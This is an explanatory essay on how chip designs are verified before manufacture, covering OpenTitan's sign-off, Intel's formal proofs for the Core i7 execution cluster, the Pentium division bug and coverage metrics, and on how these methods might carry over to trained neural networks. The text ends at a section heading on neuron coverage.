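# What chip verification can teach about assuring neural networks

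## How chips are checked before manufacture, and how a trained network differs

Chip verification means establishing, before manufacture, that a chip's design meets its specification. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Engineers need systematic methods because they cannot patch a chip's logic once it is in silicon, and no single person understands a whole modern processor. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported in January that NVIDIA's Rubin, a graphics processor for AI work, contains 336 billion transistors. NVIDIA gives the same count, spread over two pieces of silicon in one package.

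To check designs of that size, engineers divide them into blocks with stated interfaces, prove that each level of description matches the next, and measure how much of the design their tests have exercised. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, pose a similar problem of scale, and researchers have tried several of the same methods on them. But engineers choose and document a chip's structure, whereas most of what a neural network does depends on numbers that an automatic training process sets. The question for each method is therefore whether it needs structure that a designer put there or works on any artefact whose computation someone can write down.

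### One chip from specification to silicon

OpenTitan is a convenient example because its engineers work in public. It is a root of trust, a small security chip that checks whether a computer is running the code it should. Google started the project in 2018 with lowRISC, a British non-profit, and other partners. The first design is called Earl Grey.

A block of the chip begins as text. According to OpenTitan's account of its development stages, a block's author proposes a list of features and then a detailed technical specification, the project's community comments, and a technical committee votes. There is nothing to run yet, so reviewers can only compare the text with their idea of what the chip is for.

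Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's registers (small stores that hold a value from one clock tick to the next) and the logic between them. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) put the project's hardware code at about 500,000 lines. Engineers also write a test plan and a list of situations that the tests must reach. Coverage, an imperfect measure, is the share of that list that the tests have exercised. A block is ready for sign-off when it has every specified feature, engineers have fixed its known bugs, and its tests and coverage meet the targets or someone has waived the shortfall in writing. If a bug turns up after sign-off, the block returns to an earlier stage and goes through the review again.

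The team froze the RTL of Earl Grey in June 2023. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) reported coverage above 90% for the individual blocks and for the whole chip, with more than 40,000 tests running every night. But the release notes that lowRISC published two weeks later show that two of the 35 blocks fell short of 90%. The debug module had about 82% coverage and the USB block had 76%, with just under half of the USB block's tests passing. Both blocks were accepted under a waiver. Last-minute changes to another block had also caused 67 errors in an automatic check on signals that cross between different clocks. The same check had found no errors a few days before.

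Synthesis software generates the netlist, the list of gates and wires, from the frozen RTL. One line of RTL that adds two registers becomes the individual gates that carry out the addition. Engineers use equivalence checking to prove that the netlist and the RTL give the same output for every input, and hardly anyone reads the netlist to look for mistakes. Other software then gives each gate and wire a position on the silicon, and engineers check that signals will arrive in time at the intended clock speed. Janapa Reddi and Tschand point out in *Week 13*, part of a set of course notes on hardware design, that equivalence checking cannot account for effects that arise in layout or manufacture.

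OpenTitan's timeline dates tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacture, to November 2023, and validated chips to February 2024. These were engineering samples, a small batch for testing the physical silicon before anyone ordered large volumes. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how the institute's researchers analysed the security of the engineering chips and later the production chips, assuming a strong attacker. The results led to hardening measures for later tape-outs.

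The engineering samples contained faults that the team already knew about. In one, the block that samples analogue voltages could leave its low-power mode without waking the rest of the chip, then stay out of that mode and draw far more power than it should. For the first tape-out, lowRISC relied on a software workaround that made the problem rarer but did not remove it. Engineers corrected the block itself before the production tape-out. Production began in February 2025, and the chip reached customers in Chromebook laptops in March 2026, as Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026).

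### Simulation, proof and the SAT solver

Most of those nightly tests are simulations, in which engineers run a model of the design on chosen inputs and check the outputs. For example, an engineer gives a model of an adder the numbers 2 and 2 and checks that it outputs 4. A large advantage over testing a finished chip is that the engineer can inject or inspect any signal in the design. But simulation is slow. lowRISC's *How we run CI for our open source silicon projects* notes that simulating something the size of OpenTitan can take a very long time, though engineers can simulate smaller modules separately.

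Even a fast machine could not test every case in a practical amount of time. An adder for 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. A processor is harder to test because, unlike an adder, it has memory. Janapa Reddi and Tschand estimate that a simple 32-bit processor with 32 registers and one kilobyte of cache has roughly 2^10,000 possible states. A machine testing a billion states a second since the beginning of the universe would have tested about 2^88 of them.

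Formal verification replaces the sample with a computer proof that a property holds for every allowed input. For the adder, the property is that the output equals a + b. Many formal tools pass the hard part of the work to a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values for the variables that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Given the formula "p or q, and not p", a SAT solver returns p false and q true.

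To check the adder, the tool translates every gate into a piece of formula and adds a clause that is true only when the output is wrong. If the solver finds an assignment that satisfies the whole formula, its values of a and b are a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails, and the engineer can replay it in simulation. If the solver proves that no such assignment exists, the adder is correct on all 2^64 pairs, although nobody ran them. The procedure uses only the formula, so it doesn't depend on why the gates are there.

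In the worst case, the time formal verification takes grows exponentially with the size of the formula, and Janapa Reddi and Tschand consider an exhaustive proof of an entire modern processor computationally infeasible. They say formal verification works well on small critical modules such as arithmetic units, on narrow properties, and on behaviour over a fixed number of clock cycles. Although the method does not in principle depend on how a chip was designed, engineers verifying anything bigger rely heavily on the design. They divide it along the boundaries its designers drew and prove one block at a time, as Intel did with its Core i7.

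A proof is also only as good as the property it proves. The same course notes contain a probably unintentional example. The requirement in English is that a queue must never overflow. The formal version amounts to requiring that whenever the queue is full and something tries to write to it, the counter of stored items equals the queue's capacity. A faulty queue that accepts the write, destroys its oldest item and leaves the counter unchanged would satisfy this property on every clock tick. A formal tool would correctly report that the property holds, even though the chip would lose data.

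### How often the first silicon works

Chips can still contain errors after verification. The best-known failure is Intel's Pentium processor of 1994, which reached customers with a flaw that gave wrong results for certain divisions and cost the company $475 million. Far more often, engineers find the error while the first chips are still in the laboratory. They then revise the design and have it manufactured again before production starts, which is called a respin. Respins are also expensive. *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* (Nenni, 2026) puts the cost of a set of masks, the patterned plates from which a factory prints a chip, at tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced processes.

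The standard figures on respins come from a survey by Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects (chips whose circuits are fixed at manufacture) and 284 on FPGAs (chips whose logic the buyer can reconfigure). Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were late. Siemens EDA's article presenting the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports that only 5% of IC/ASIC respondents had first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

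The survey counts spins before production, as Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2022) explains, so this does not mean that 95% of projects sold broken chips. A project that needed three spins may have shipped a good product. Companies differ in how many attempts they accept. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said in May 2026 that engineers there keep their jobs if the second version works and lose them if it takes more. Yet in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, an article on the 2024 results, an executive at the design-software company Synopsys said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Earl Grey took two tape-outs to reach production, and the engineering samples were planned from the start.

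The trend also needs careful reading because the survey changed how it recruits participants. For about twenty years some 30% of projects succeeded with first silicon, and in 2022 the figure was 24%. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey recruited from industry lists up to 2022, and that since 2024 a commercial sample provider has supplied participants, who must first show relevant experience. The fall from 24% to 14.4% therefore spans the change in recruitment. The later fall from 14.4% to 5% is better evidence because it came after the change, but 5% of 320 people is only 16 answers, and the sample leans towards processors and AI accelerators.

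Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that risk has moved from the blocks to the interactions between hardware, firmware and workloads, so a finished product can fail even when every block is correct, coverage has reached its target and the formal properties have passed. The company, which has an interest in the subject because it sells verification tools, states that the study does not establish that AI acceleration, security requirements or any other single factor lowers first-silicon success. In the 2022 survey, design errors were the leading cause of functional flaws, but engineers also regularly complained of specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing.

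### What a trained network consists of

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long sequence of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit is the neuron, which outputs one number, its activation, for each input. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The simplest function in common use is ReLU, written max(0, x), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give a total of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. The inputs 1 and 4 give a total of 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so the activation is 0.

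Researchers who want to prove properties of neural networks prefer ReLU activations because each neuron then has just two cases, on and off. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, so verifying a small network can run into the same kind of explosion in cases as verifying a small processor.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens, represents each one as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list using information from other tokens' lists, and a group of neurons then processes each list separately. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

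A deployed model has a designed part, the computation graph and the code that runs it, and a learned part, the weights. The graph is the sequence of operations, which engineers choose, document and program much as they would any other software. Training sets the weights. It starts from more or less random numbers, compares the network's outputs with examples, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

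Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how little of a large neural network is designed compared with how much is trained. In November 2026 the company released the model's weights for anyone to run, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set by training. The designed part of such a model can be described briefly. For the predecessor, Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis lists which layers use which type of attention and reports 896 specialised groups of neurons, called experts, of which the model activates 16 at a time. Engineers chose the number of experts, and training then set the weights that determine what each one does and which 16 are used. A weights file usually labels each table of numbers with its place in the graph, so a reader can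 find the numbers belonging to expert 212 in layer 40, but no document explains what that expert is for.

A netlist is hardly more readable than a file of weights, but software generated it from RTL that people wrote, equivalence checking confirms that it matches that RTL, and the RTL is checked against a specification. For the weights, there is only the training objective, which scores outputs on examples. It does not specify what the network must do on inputs unlike those examples or what any particular part must do. Engineers can still run the network, which is equivalent to simulating a chip. For a small network, they can even write the entire computation as a formula and give it to a solver, much as with the adder, but someone must first decide what property to prove because there is no block specification to take it from.

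## Intel's Core i7: proving one block of a processor correct

### The Pentium division bug

Formal verification of arithmetic became a priority at Intel after the Pentium division bug of 1994. Intel's previous processor, the 486, computed a quotient one binary digit at a time, as in long division. The Pentium used a faster method called SRT, which produces two binary digits per step. At each step, the chip uses the leading digits of the divisor d and the remainder p to look up the next quotient digit q in a table. This digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The chip then computes the next remainder, 4(p − qd), and repeats.

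Because digits can be negative, a later step can correct for a digit that was slightly too large. Edelman (1997) explains the limit on such corrections in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*. The current digit and all later ones can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + ..., which is 8/3, so the remainder must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor d. If the remainder is almost at that limit, the correct digit is 2, and the next remainder is about 4(8/3 − 2)d, which is 8/3 of d again. If the table gives 0 instead, the next remainder is about ten times d, and no later digits can correct the quotient.

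Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 where they should have held 2. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, reconstructed the table by examining a faulty chip's transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect. Intel blamed a script that had dropped a few entries while transferring the table to the circuit. Shirriff doesn't believe this, because the missing entries match the mathematical mistake of using the wrong boundary line for the region of the table that should contain 2.

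Although five of the 2,048 entries were bad, only about 1 in 9 billion random divisions went wrong. Edelman proves that the chip can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row at particular places in its binary form. Even then, the error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Intel's testers found the flaw in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October a mathematician named Nicely, who was computing reciprocals of prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441.

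Intel and IBM disagreed about how much the flaw mattered. Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* by Sharangpani and Barton (1994), put the typical user's risk at one error every 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, calculated that someone doing 15 minutes of calculations a day could expect one every 24 days. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel, and nobody except Nicely seems to have noticed the bug in actual use. Intel still replaced everyone's faulty chips, which cost it the $475 million.

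More tests of the usual kind might not have helped. Edelman quotes the computer scientist Pratt, who pointed out that engineers will not try to write a test for a table entry they believe is unreachable. If they are wrong, even a very thorough set of tests is unlikely to catch the missing entry.

Intel had funded academic research on formal verification since 1990, before the bug, according to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a set of slides by an Intel engineer. But in early 1995 it set up its own research group. By 1998 the group had verified the whole floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, the part that calculates with numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent. Intel has used the technology in product development since 1999. O'Leary also cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug would by then have cost $12 billion, because Intel was selling many more chips.

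### Choosing what to prove

Formal verification mostly supplemented testing during its first decade at Intel. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes a project in which formal verification became the main method for validating a large part of a flagship processor.

A Core i7 has several cores, and Intel divides each core into clusters. The front-end cluster fetches a program's instructions and translates them into simpler microinstructions. The out-of-order cluster decides when each microinstruction can run, the execution cluster does the calculations, and the memory cluster exchanges data with the rest of the machine. The code for one cluster is usually a few hundred thousand lines long. Intel divides each cluster into units. The execution cluster has six, including one each for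 integers, floating-point numbers and memory addresses.

Intel's engineers worked on the whole execution cluster rather than one unit at a time, even though smaller circuits are easier to prove correct. They had moved up to the cluster during the Pentium 4 project because it was the smallest part of the design with clean, well-documented interfaces. To prove a single unit correct, they would have had to work out for themselves what inputs it would receive from neighbouring units. The testers also worked on whole clusters, so the two groups could compare what they had checked.

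The execution cluster suited formal verification in other ways too. Most of it consists of pipelines, in which data enters and a result comes out a fixed number of clock ticks later. The team could also leave memory and caches out of its model and describe only the addresses and data that cross the boundary with the memory cluster.

As with the 32-bit adder, testing could not cover every case. A single instruction that takes two 80-bit floating-point numbers has 2^160 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test even on the finished processor, which ran at 2.66 GHz. Kaivola and colleagues report that before manufacture, a simulation of the full chip ran at only 2 to 3 Hz, so one computer would need about 30 to 40 years to simulate one second of the chip's operation. They estimate that all the simulation Intel ran on a large server farm before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes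 of operation of one real processor.

Engineers usually handle this with coverage-driven testing, aiming random inputs at the situations on their coverage list. For the execution cluster, the team dropped coverage-driven testing entirely but still used simulation. Engineers simulated the cluster extensively early in the design, ran a moderate number of stress tests, and fell back on simulation where the proofs were late.

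### Symbolic simulation

The proofs relied on symbolic simulation, which is easiest to explain with a small circuit. A two-way selector has two data inputs, a and b, and a control input, s. It outputs a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. The three inputs have eight possible combinations of values, so testing them all with an ordinary simulator would take eight runs.

In symbolic simulation, the engineer sets the inputs to the symbols s, a and b instead of 0s and 1s, and each gate combines the expressions it receives. One AND gate in the selector receives s and a, and outputs "s and a". An inverter turns s into "not s", and another AND gate combines this with b. The last gate, an OR, outputs "(s and a) or (not s and b)". The computer then compares this expression with the specification, "if s then a, otherwise b". They are the same function, so a single run shows that the selector is correct in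 all eight cases.

The same procedure can cover all 2^160 pairs of inputs to an 80-bit instruction if the expressions stay small enough to store. Intel usually represents them as binary decision diagrams. Each is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, always in the same order and simplified so that equal functions have identical diagrams. This makes comparing two functions trivial, but the diagrams can become enormous. For multiplication, their size grows exponentially with the number of bits. *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (Kaivola and Bar Kama, 2022) describes the size of the expressions as the limiting factor in what engineers can compute.

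One way to keep expressions small is to use a special value, X, which means "unknown". An AND gate with inputs X and 0 outputs 0, because its output is 0 whenever either input is 0. With inputs X and 1, it outputs X. Suppose an engineer wants to check only that the selector outputs a when s is 1. The engineer sets s to 1, leaves a as a name and sets b to X. The AND gate attached to b also receives "not s", which is 0, so that gate outputs 0 and the selector outputs a. This check covers both values of b without including b in any expression.

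A simulation with Xs over-approximates the real circuit, which means it covers everything the circuit can do and possibly some things it can't. For example, if a and b are both 1, a real selector outputs 1 whatever the value of s. But if s is X in the simulation, both AND gates and the OR gate output X, because the simulator doesn't record that s and "not s" are opposites. A property that holds in spite of the Xs therefore holds for the real circuit, but an X in the result may be a false alarm. The engineer has to trace it to its source and perhaps replace the X there with a name.

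Engineers can also tell the simulator to replace the value of any internal wire with X, at every clock tick or only at some. For example, when verifying an addition, they can blank out a multiplier that shares some of the same wiring. A bad choice can prevent a valid proof but cannot produce a false one. The simulation, like a SAT solver, would work on any circuit made of gates, but to choose well by hand, an engineer needs to know what the wires are for.

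### What the team proved about each microinstruction

The cluster implemented more than 2,700 microinstructions, each of which could enter through one or more ports. For every microinstruction op and every port p that could receive it, the team proved a statement of this form:

D(p, op) ∧ D_E(p, op) ∧ D_I(p, op) ⇒ wb(p) = spec(op, src(p))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The source data is src(p), the result that the cluster writes back is wb(p), and spec is the function in the formal specification. On the left, D is a set of basic constraints for running that microinstruction on that port, D_E contains assumptions about the signals that arrive from other clusters, and D_I contains constraints on the cluster's own internal signals. If all these constraints hold, the written-back result equals the specified function of the source data. For an integer addition, spec adds the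 two source numbers. Some specifications leave part of the result undefined, and for those the team proved a weaker condition than strict equality.

The engineers could verify most microinstructions with one symbolic simulation from input to output, but they had to divide the problem for harder arithmetic. They split the possible inputs to floating-point addition into cases and simulated each case separately, and they split multiplication into stages.

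O'Leary works through an example with a circuit that computes A × B + C. The circuit first recodes B as a series of digits Bₙ, so that B is the sum of Bₙ × 2^(kn), where k is the number of bits by which each digit shifts. It then multiplies A by each digit, adds up these partial products with the appropriate shifts, and finally adds C. Symbolic simulation checks each stage against a small specification of its own. A theorem prover, which is a program that checks mathematical derivations, then confirms the algebra:

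sum of (A × Bₙ) × 2^(kn) + C = A × (sum of Bₙ × 2^(kn)) + C = A × B + C

The last step matters because correct stages can still fit together wrongly or leave something out, making the multiplier incorrect. Hierarchical decomposition always requires proving both that each part meets its specification and that the specifications of the parts together imply the specification of the whole. In this example, it also requires a circuit that contains the partial products and an engineer who knows which wires carry them.

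Division repeats the same step many times, so the engineers could verify one step and then show that repeating it gives the right quotient. For SRT division, part of the proof is that a remainder no larger than 8/3 of the divisor in absolute value stays within that bound after each step. The faulty Pentium table would fail this check. Edelman mentions that the computer scientist Bryant devised a checker of this kind that uses binary decision diagrams to test such tables, although it was not clear that anyone could have applied it directly to the Pentium chip.

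### The invariant and the interface assumptions

The team assumed the internal constraints, D_I, in the proofs about microinstructions and then had to prove them separately. The constraints are necessary because each symbolic run starts with the cluster in a completely unknown state, not in the state it has after being switched on. This lets one run cover the microinstruction at any moment in the chip's life. But *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) explains that engineers then have to formulate and prove by hand which states the circuit can reach. Otherwise a proof may fail because of a state that never occurs.

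They do this with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Finding one can be hard even when the fact to prove is obvious. Consider a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each tick and returns to 0 after 6. It never shows 5. But "the counter doesn't show 5" is not an invariant, because a counter showing 3 satisfies it and would show 5 at the next tick. To complete the proof, someone has to notice that the counter is always even. This is an invariant because 0 is even and every step takes an even number to an even number, and it rules out 5 because 5 is odd.

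The invariant for the Core i7's execution cluster, I, had roughly 800 parts. The team proved that I holds once the circuit has finished initialising, that every step preserves it, and that it supplies the missing internal constraints:

D ∧ D_E ∧ I ∧ I_E ⇒ D_I

Here I_E is a further invariant about the control signals that enter the cluster. Kaivola and colleagues attribute the large number of parts to clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock in idle circuits. If the clocks always ran, a restriction on the cluster's inputs would spread to many internal registers automatically. But a register whose clock has stopped keeps an old value, and the engineers have to prove that this value also satisfies the restriction.

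Other proofs covered how microinstructions work together. Processors often pass a result straight to the next calculation without storing it first, which is called bypassing. The team set out to prove that each unit receives the right value, whether bypassed or stored. It also worked on proving that the cluster's registers keep their contents when no microinstruction is supposed to change them.

The environment constraints are interface assumptions about signals that other clusters produce, so no proof about the execution cluster could establish them. Kaivola and colleagues automatically translated all of these assumptions into checkers, pieces of code that watch the signals during a simulation and report any violation. The checkers ran alongside the ordinary tests of the full chip. The team found this extremely useful for weeding out assumptions that were wrong or too restrictive, and refined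 many of them as a result.

An overly restrictive assumption is dangerous because the resulting proof looks just like a good one. If the engineers assume that a certain combination of signals never arrives, and it does, the proof does not cover what happens next. The checkers reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the evidence for the assumptions comes from simulations that run at only 2 or 3 Hz and cover far fewer inputs than the proofs do.

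### The five bugs that the proofs missed

The project took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working on it at a time. A normal team for testing a cluster is about that size or slightly smaller. Because the design kept changing, the engineers reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week. The nightly runs caught most of the bugs. By tape-out, the team had finished verifying the calculations and the control logic, but they did some of the work on bypassing and most of the work on registers later.

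Three bugs in this cluster reached silicon, the fewest of any cluster in the design, and Intel had to fix them before the chip was ready for production. The result is encouraging, but the comparison isn't controlled, since the clusters do different jobs and Intel had been verifying this one's arithmetic for a decade. Tests of the full chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed.

| Bug | Where it was found | Why the proofs missed it |
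|---|---|---|
| Storing negative infinity wrongly signalled an event when the data came by bypass from another unit | Silicon | The formal specification was incomplete and treated the signal as "don't care" |
| When two threads broadcast a mode setting at the same moment, one thread's value overwrote the other's | Silicon | The team had not yet verified that logic |
| Certain memory accesses produced the wrong type of fault | Silicon | The cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster correctly, but the protocol was wrong |
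| A floating-point precision flag was raised when it should not have been | Full-chip tests | The code and the specification both came from an earlier project and lacked an intended change |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the flags of the next comparison | Full-chip tests | The team had not yet verified that part of the control logic |

Three of the five bugs therefore came from incorrect specifications and two from unfinished work. Kaivola and colleagues conclude that none of the bugs was missed because of a failure in their methodology. That seems fair for the mathematics, but rather generous if the methodology includes writing the specifications. The bug in the precision flag is especially awkward. A proof that a design matches its specification is worth less when both derive from the same old files, because both can contain the same mistake. Kaivola and colleagues think an automatic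 comparison with the separate model used in simulation would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors.

The wrong memory fault shows how a chip can fail even when every block is correct. Someone also has to check the protocol against what the whole processor is supposed to do.

### What people had to supply

Much of the twenty person-years went into writing specifications. Kaivola and colleagues found Intel's two-volume manuals describing its instructions very helpful as a starting point. But the manuals sometimes left a result undefined even though the chip had to behave in one particular way to remain compatible with its predecessors. The microinstructions that took the most work were internal ones that customers never see and that often lacked precise documentation.

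O'Leary says that clear specifications are "more valuable than gold" and that engineers can write them for arithmetic. For other functions, the designers' intentions exist mostly as English text, tables, diagrams and fragments of pseudo-code. The execution cluster was therefore a favourable case, because addition has a definition that doesn't depend on Intel. There is no comparable definition of good behaviour for most of a processor, let alone for a language model.

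The proofs also depended on interfaces that stayed the same while the code behind them changed. Seger (2015), in *Formal Hardware Verification*, describes an Intel design with 3.5 million lines of code, of which engineers changed 250,000 in one week. A proof that relies only on the cluster's inputs and outputs can remain valid through many such changes, but one that refers to the wires between the stages of a multiplier may break whenever a designer rearranges them. Seger calls decompositions that depend on such internal wires "very fragile", and Kaivola and Bar Kama report that they take a lot of work to maintain. Intel's engineers prefer to verify an operation in one piece and divide it only when the computation would otherwise be too large.

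Finding the invariant also required knowledge of the design. Kaivola and colleagues call the search for hardware invariants "something of a black art". Symbolic simulation helped because the verifiers could follow a calculation through the circuit signal by signal and discuss it with the designers, who often knew why a certain state could not occur.

Finally, the team had a stock of recipes from earlier projects, such as the case split for addition and the stages for multiplication. A recipe lets engineers plan the work and reuse much of the code. Without one, verifying a circuit can become a research problem with no predictable end, which is one reason formal verification is often late. O'Leary notes that many of Intel's later proofs derive from the ones for the Pentium 4. Kaivola and colleagues found it considerably easier to repeat the Core i7 effort on later projects, so doing it again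 would take less than the original twenty person-years. But that figure excludes the years of earlier work on which the project built.

### Automating the decomposition

According to Seger, by 2015 Intel was routinely using this approach to verify all of the more than 3,000 microinstructions in the execution cluster. By 2022 there were over 5,000, and Kaivola and Bar Kama wrote that symbolic simulation had been the main method of verifying these circuits for more than twenty years. Intel's engineers have also reused the proofs to look for data leaks. Outside Intel, *Forbench* (2026) adds symbolic reasoning to the kind of test code that engineers already write for ordinary simulation.

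Kaivola and Bar Kama describe an algorithm that decides which wires to blank out with X, a job that once needed an expert. It first runs a rough simulation to find the control signals that are fixed at 0 or 1 at each clock tick. Then it works backwards from the result, keeps the wires that could still affect it and replaces everything else with X. For example, if a selector's control input is fixed at 1 at a certain tick, the algorithm can discard the whole circuit behind the unselected data input for that tick, and no one has to identify that circuit as, say, a multiplier.

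The engineers tried this on a new set of instructions for 16-bit floating-point numbers. They verified all of them, including multiplication and division, from input to output with no internal stages. The effort for the combined multiply-and-add instruction fell from several quarters to a couple of weeks, partly because shorter numbers keep the expressions smaller. In one of the bugs they found, the exact result was so close to zero that the chip should have returned zero, but it returned the negative number nearest to zero that it could represent in normal form.

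In 2026, researchers are handing more of the remaining work to AI. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a system by Qayyum and colleagues in which a language model splits a design into modules and proposes invariants and interface properties for them. A solver checks each property before the system uses it in a larger proof. *SLED-IFV* (2026) takes a similar approach to proofs about where information can flow in a chip. On the Ibex processor, a proof that had not finished after 12 hours finished in 55.8 seconds once the language model suggested extra conditions. A wrong suggestion can waste time, but the solver will not accept it.

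Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles and NVIDIA ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*. They built a system in which AI agents search for helper assertions, which play the same role as "the counter is even" in the example above. A formal tool must prove every one of these assertions. They tested the system on 587 properties from 13 families of designs, five of them from commercial processors. It proved an average of 80.5% of the properties per family, compared with 36.4% for the best alternative. For the commercial designs, checking a finished proof took a median of 7.3 minutes, while the formal tool alone had not settled the same properties after 12 hours.

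So finding invariants, long an obscure skill, is becoming something that a company can buy by the hour. Ding and colleagues sorted the helpers into layers by dependency and found that 59% of those in the upper layers relate several modules of the design, compared with 35% in the lower layers. Often no single module stores the information that such a helper needs, so the agents write extra bookkeeping code, for example to count the items at each stage of a pipeline. This code observes the design without affecting it.

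*QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026) goes further and reports that splitting a proof by modules or clock cycles stops working when engineers want to compare a circuit with a separate reference program. Its agents instead write and test intermediate descriptions of the circuit. The useful places to divide a proof are therefore not always the boundaries that designers drew. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to verify an artefact without designed blocks, but the agents in all these cases had readable code to work from.

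People still decide what to prove. Human experts wrote the properties for the commercial designs in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Ding and colleagues say they have not automated sign-off, which would also require a complete set of properties. A group at Stanford is trying to generate many of the properties automatically from information a chip's architects provide.

Agents can at least help find mistakes in a specification. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the scripts for a proof that a multicore processor follows a simpler model of its instructions. The agents were free to change invariants and intermediate results, since these don't affect the final theorem. While working on the proof, they noticed that the specification of the more complex core allowed behaviour that the simpler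 model ruled out. They produced examples and proposed the correct fix.

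## Coverage: measuring how much of a chip or a network has been tested

Intel could drop coverage-driven testing for the Core i7's execution cluster because it had proofs to use instead. Engineers still rely mainly on simulation for the other clusters and for most chips, so they need a way to tell when they have tested enough. Kaivola and colleagues describe coverage-driven testing as the main method in Intel's simulation work. A coverage figure gives the share of listed cases that the tests have reached, so its usefulness depends on which cases are on the list.

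### Code coverage and functional coverage

Code coverage takes its list of things to test directly from the RTL. While the tests run, the simulator records which lines have executed, which way each if-statement went, and which wires have switched between 0 and 1. If a design includes a queue that holds up to four items and no test has ever filled it, the line that raises the "full" signal has never executed, and the engineer can see that a test is missing.

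Code coverage cannot reveal code that is missing. Suppose the designer forgot the lines that refuse a fifth item. Tests can then execute every line of the queue without trying to add a fifth item, and coverage reaches 100% with the bug still there.

Functional coverage is meant to deal with this. Engineers write the list of cases to test themselves, mostly from the specification. For the queue, the list would include a write when the queue is full, a read when it is empty, and a read and a write on the same clock tick. "Write when full" stays on the list even though the designer omitted it from the design, so some test has to try it.

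Engineers also list combinations of situations, because many bugs appear only when two unusual things happen at once. For example, each of a floating-point adder's two inputs can be one of five kinds of number: zero, a tiny number stored in a special format, an ordinary number, infinity, or a marker for an undefined result. If the adder can also round in four ways, there are 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations. One of the bugs that Intel's proofs missed occurred only when negative infinity was combined with data that arrived by bypass from another unit. A list that combined special values with the routes data can take would have included that case.

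Engineers then try to hit everything on the list with random tests. Purely random inputs would take too long, since a random 32-bit number is zero only about once in 4.3 billion tries. So engineers bias the generator. If it picks zero one time in 20, for instance, two inputs are both zero in about one test in 400. After each batch, engineers check what the tests have missed, adjust the biases and run more. According to Kaivola and colleagues, progress toward any coverage goal usually becomes extremely hard at some point well below 100%.

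Coverage records only that a situation occurred. Engineers check whether the chip handled it correctly by comparing its behaviour with a reference model, a separate program that computes what should have happened. For the execution cluster, the reference model was mainly a simulator that specified the intended behaviour of every microinstruction.

### Why a short list can be enough

Intel relied on lists of a few thousand situations, even though a single instruction has 2^160 possible pairs of inputs. Kaivola and colleagues explain that engineers list all the interesting situations they can think of and try to hit them with random tests, with the "implicit intention" that the same tests will also hit most of the interesting situations they didn't think of.

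Kaivola and colleagues warn against writing a test by hand to hit one particular case. A handwritten test that adds two zeros covers that case but tests little else. A hundred random tests that happen to add two zeros will differ in what ran just before, where the data came from and what else the chip was doing. They say the method is very powerful in practice and results in remarkably clean designs, provided engineers choose the situations carefully and avoid such handwritten tests.

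The argument assumes that a chip's structure is closely related to its intended behaviour. Designers wrote each piece of logic for a purpose, so if a line has never been executed, its purpose has usually not been tested. Inputs in the same listed situation mostly pass through the same logic, so a correct result for one is evidence that the chip handles the others correctly. Engineers also know where the awkward cases are likely to be because they made the design decisions, such as how many items the queue would hold. When they are wrong about their own design, as they were when they believed that some Pentium table entries were unreachable, the list of situations is wrong too.

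### Counting neurons instead of lines

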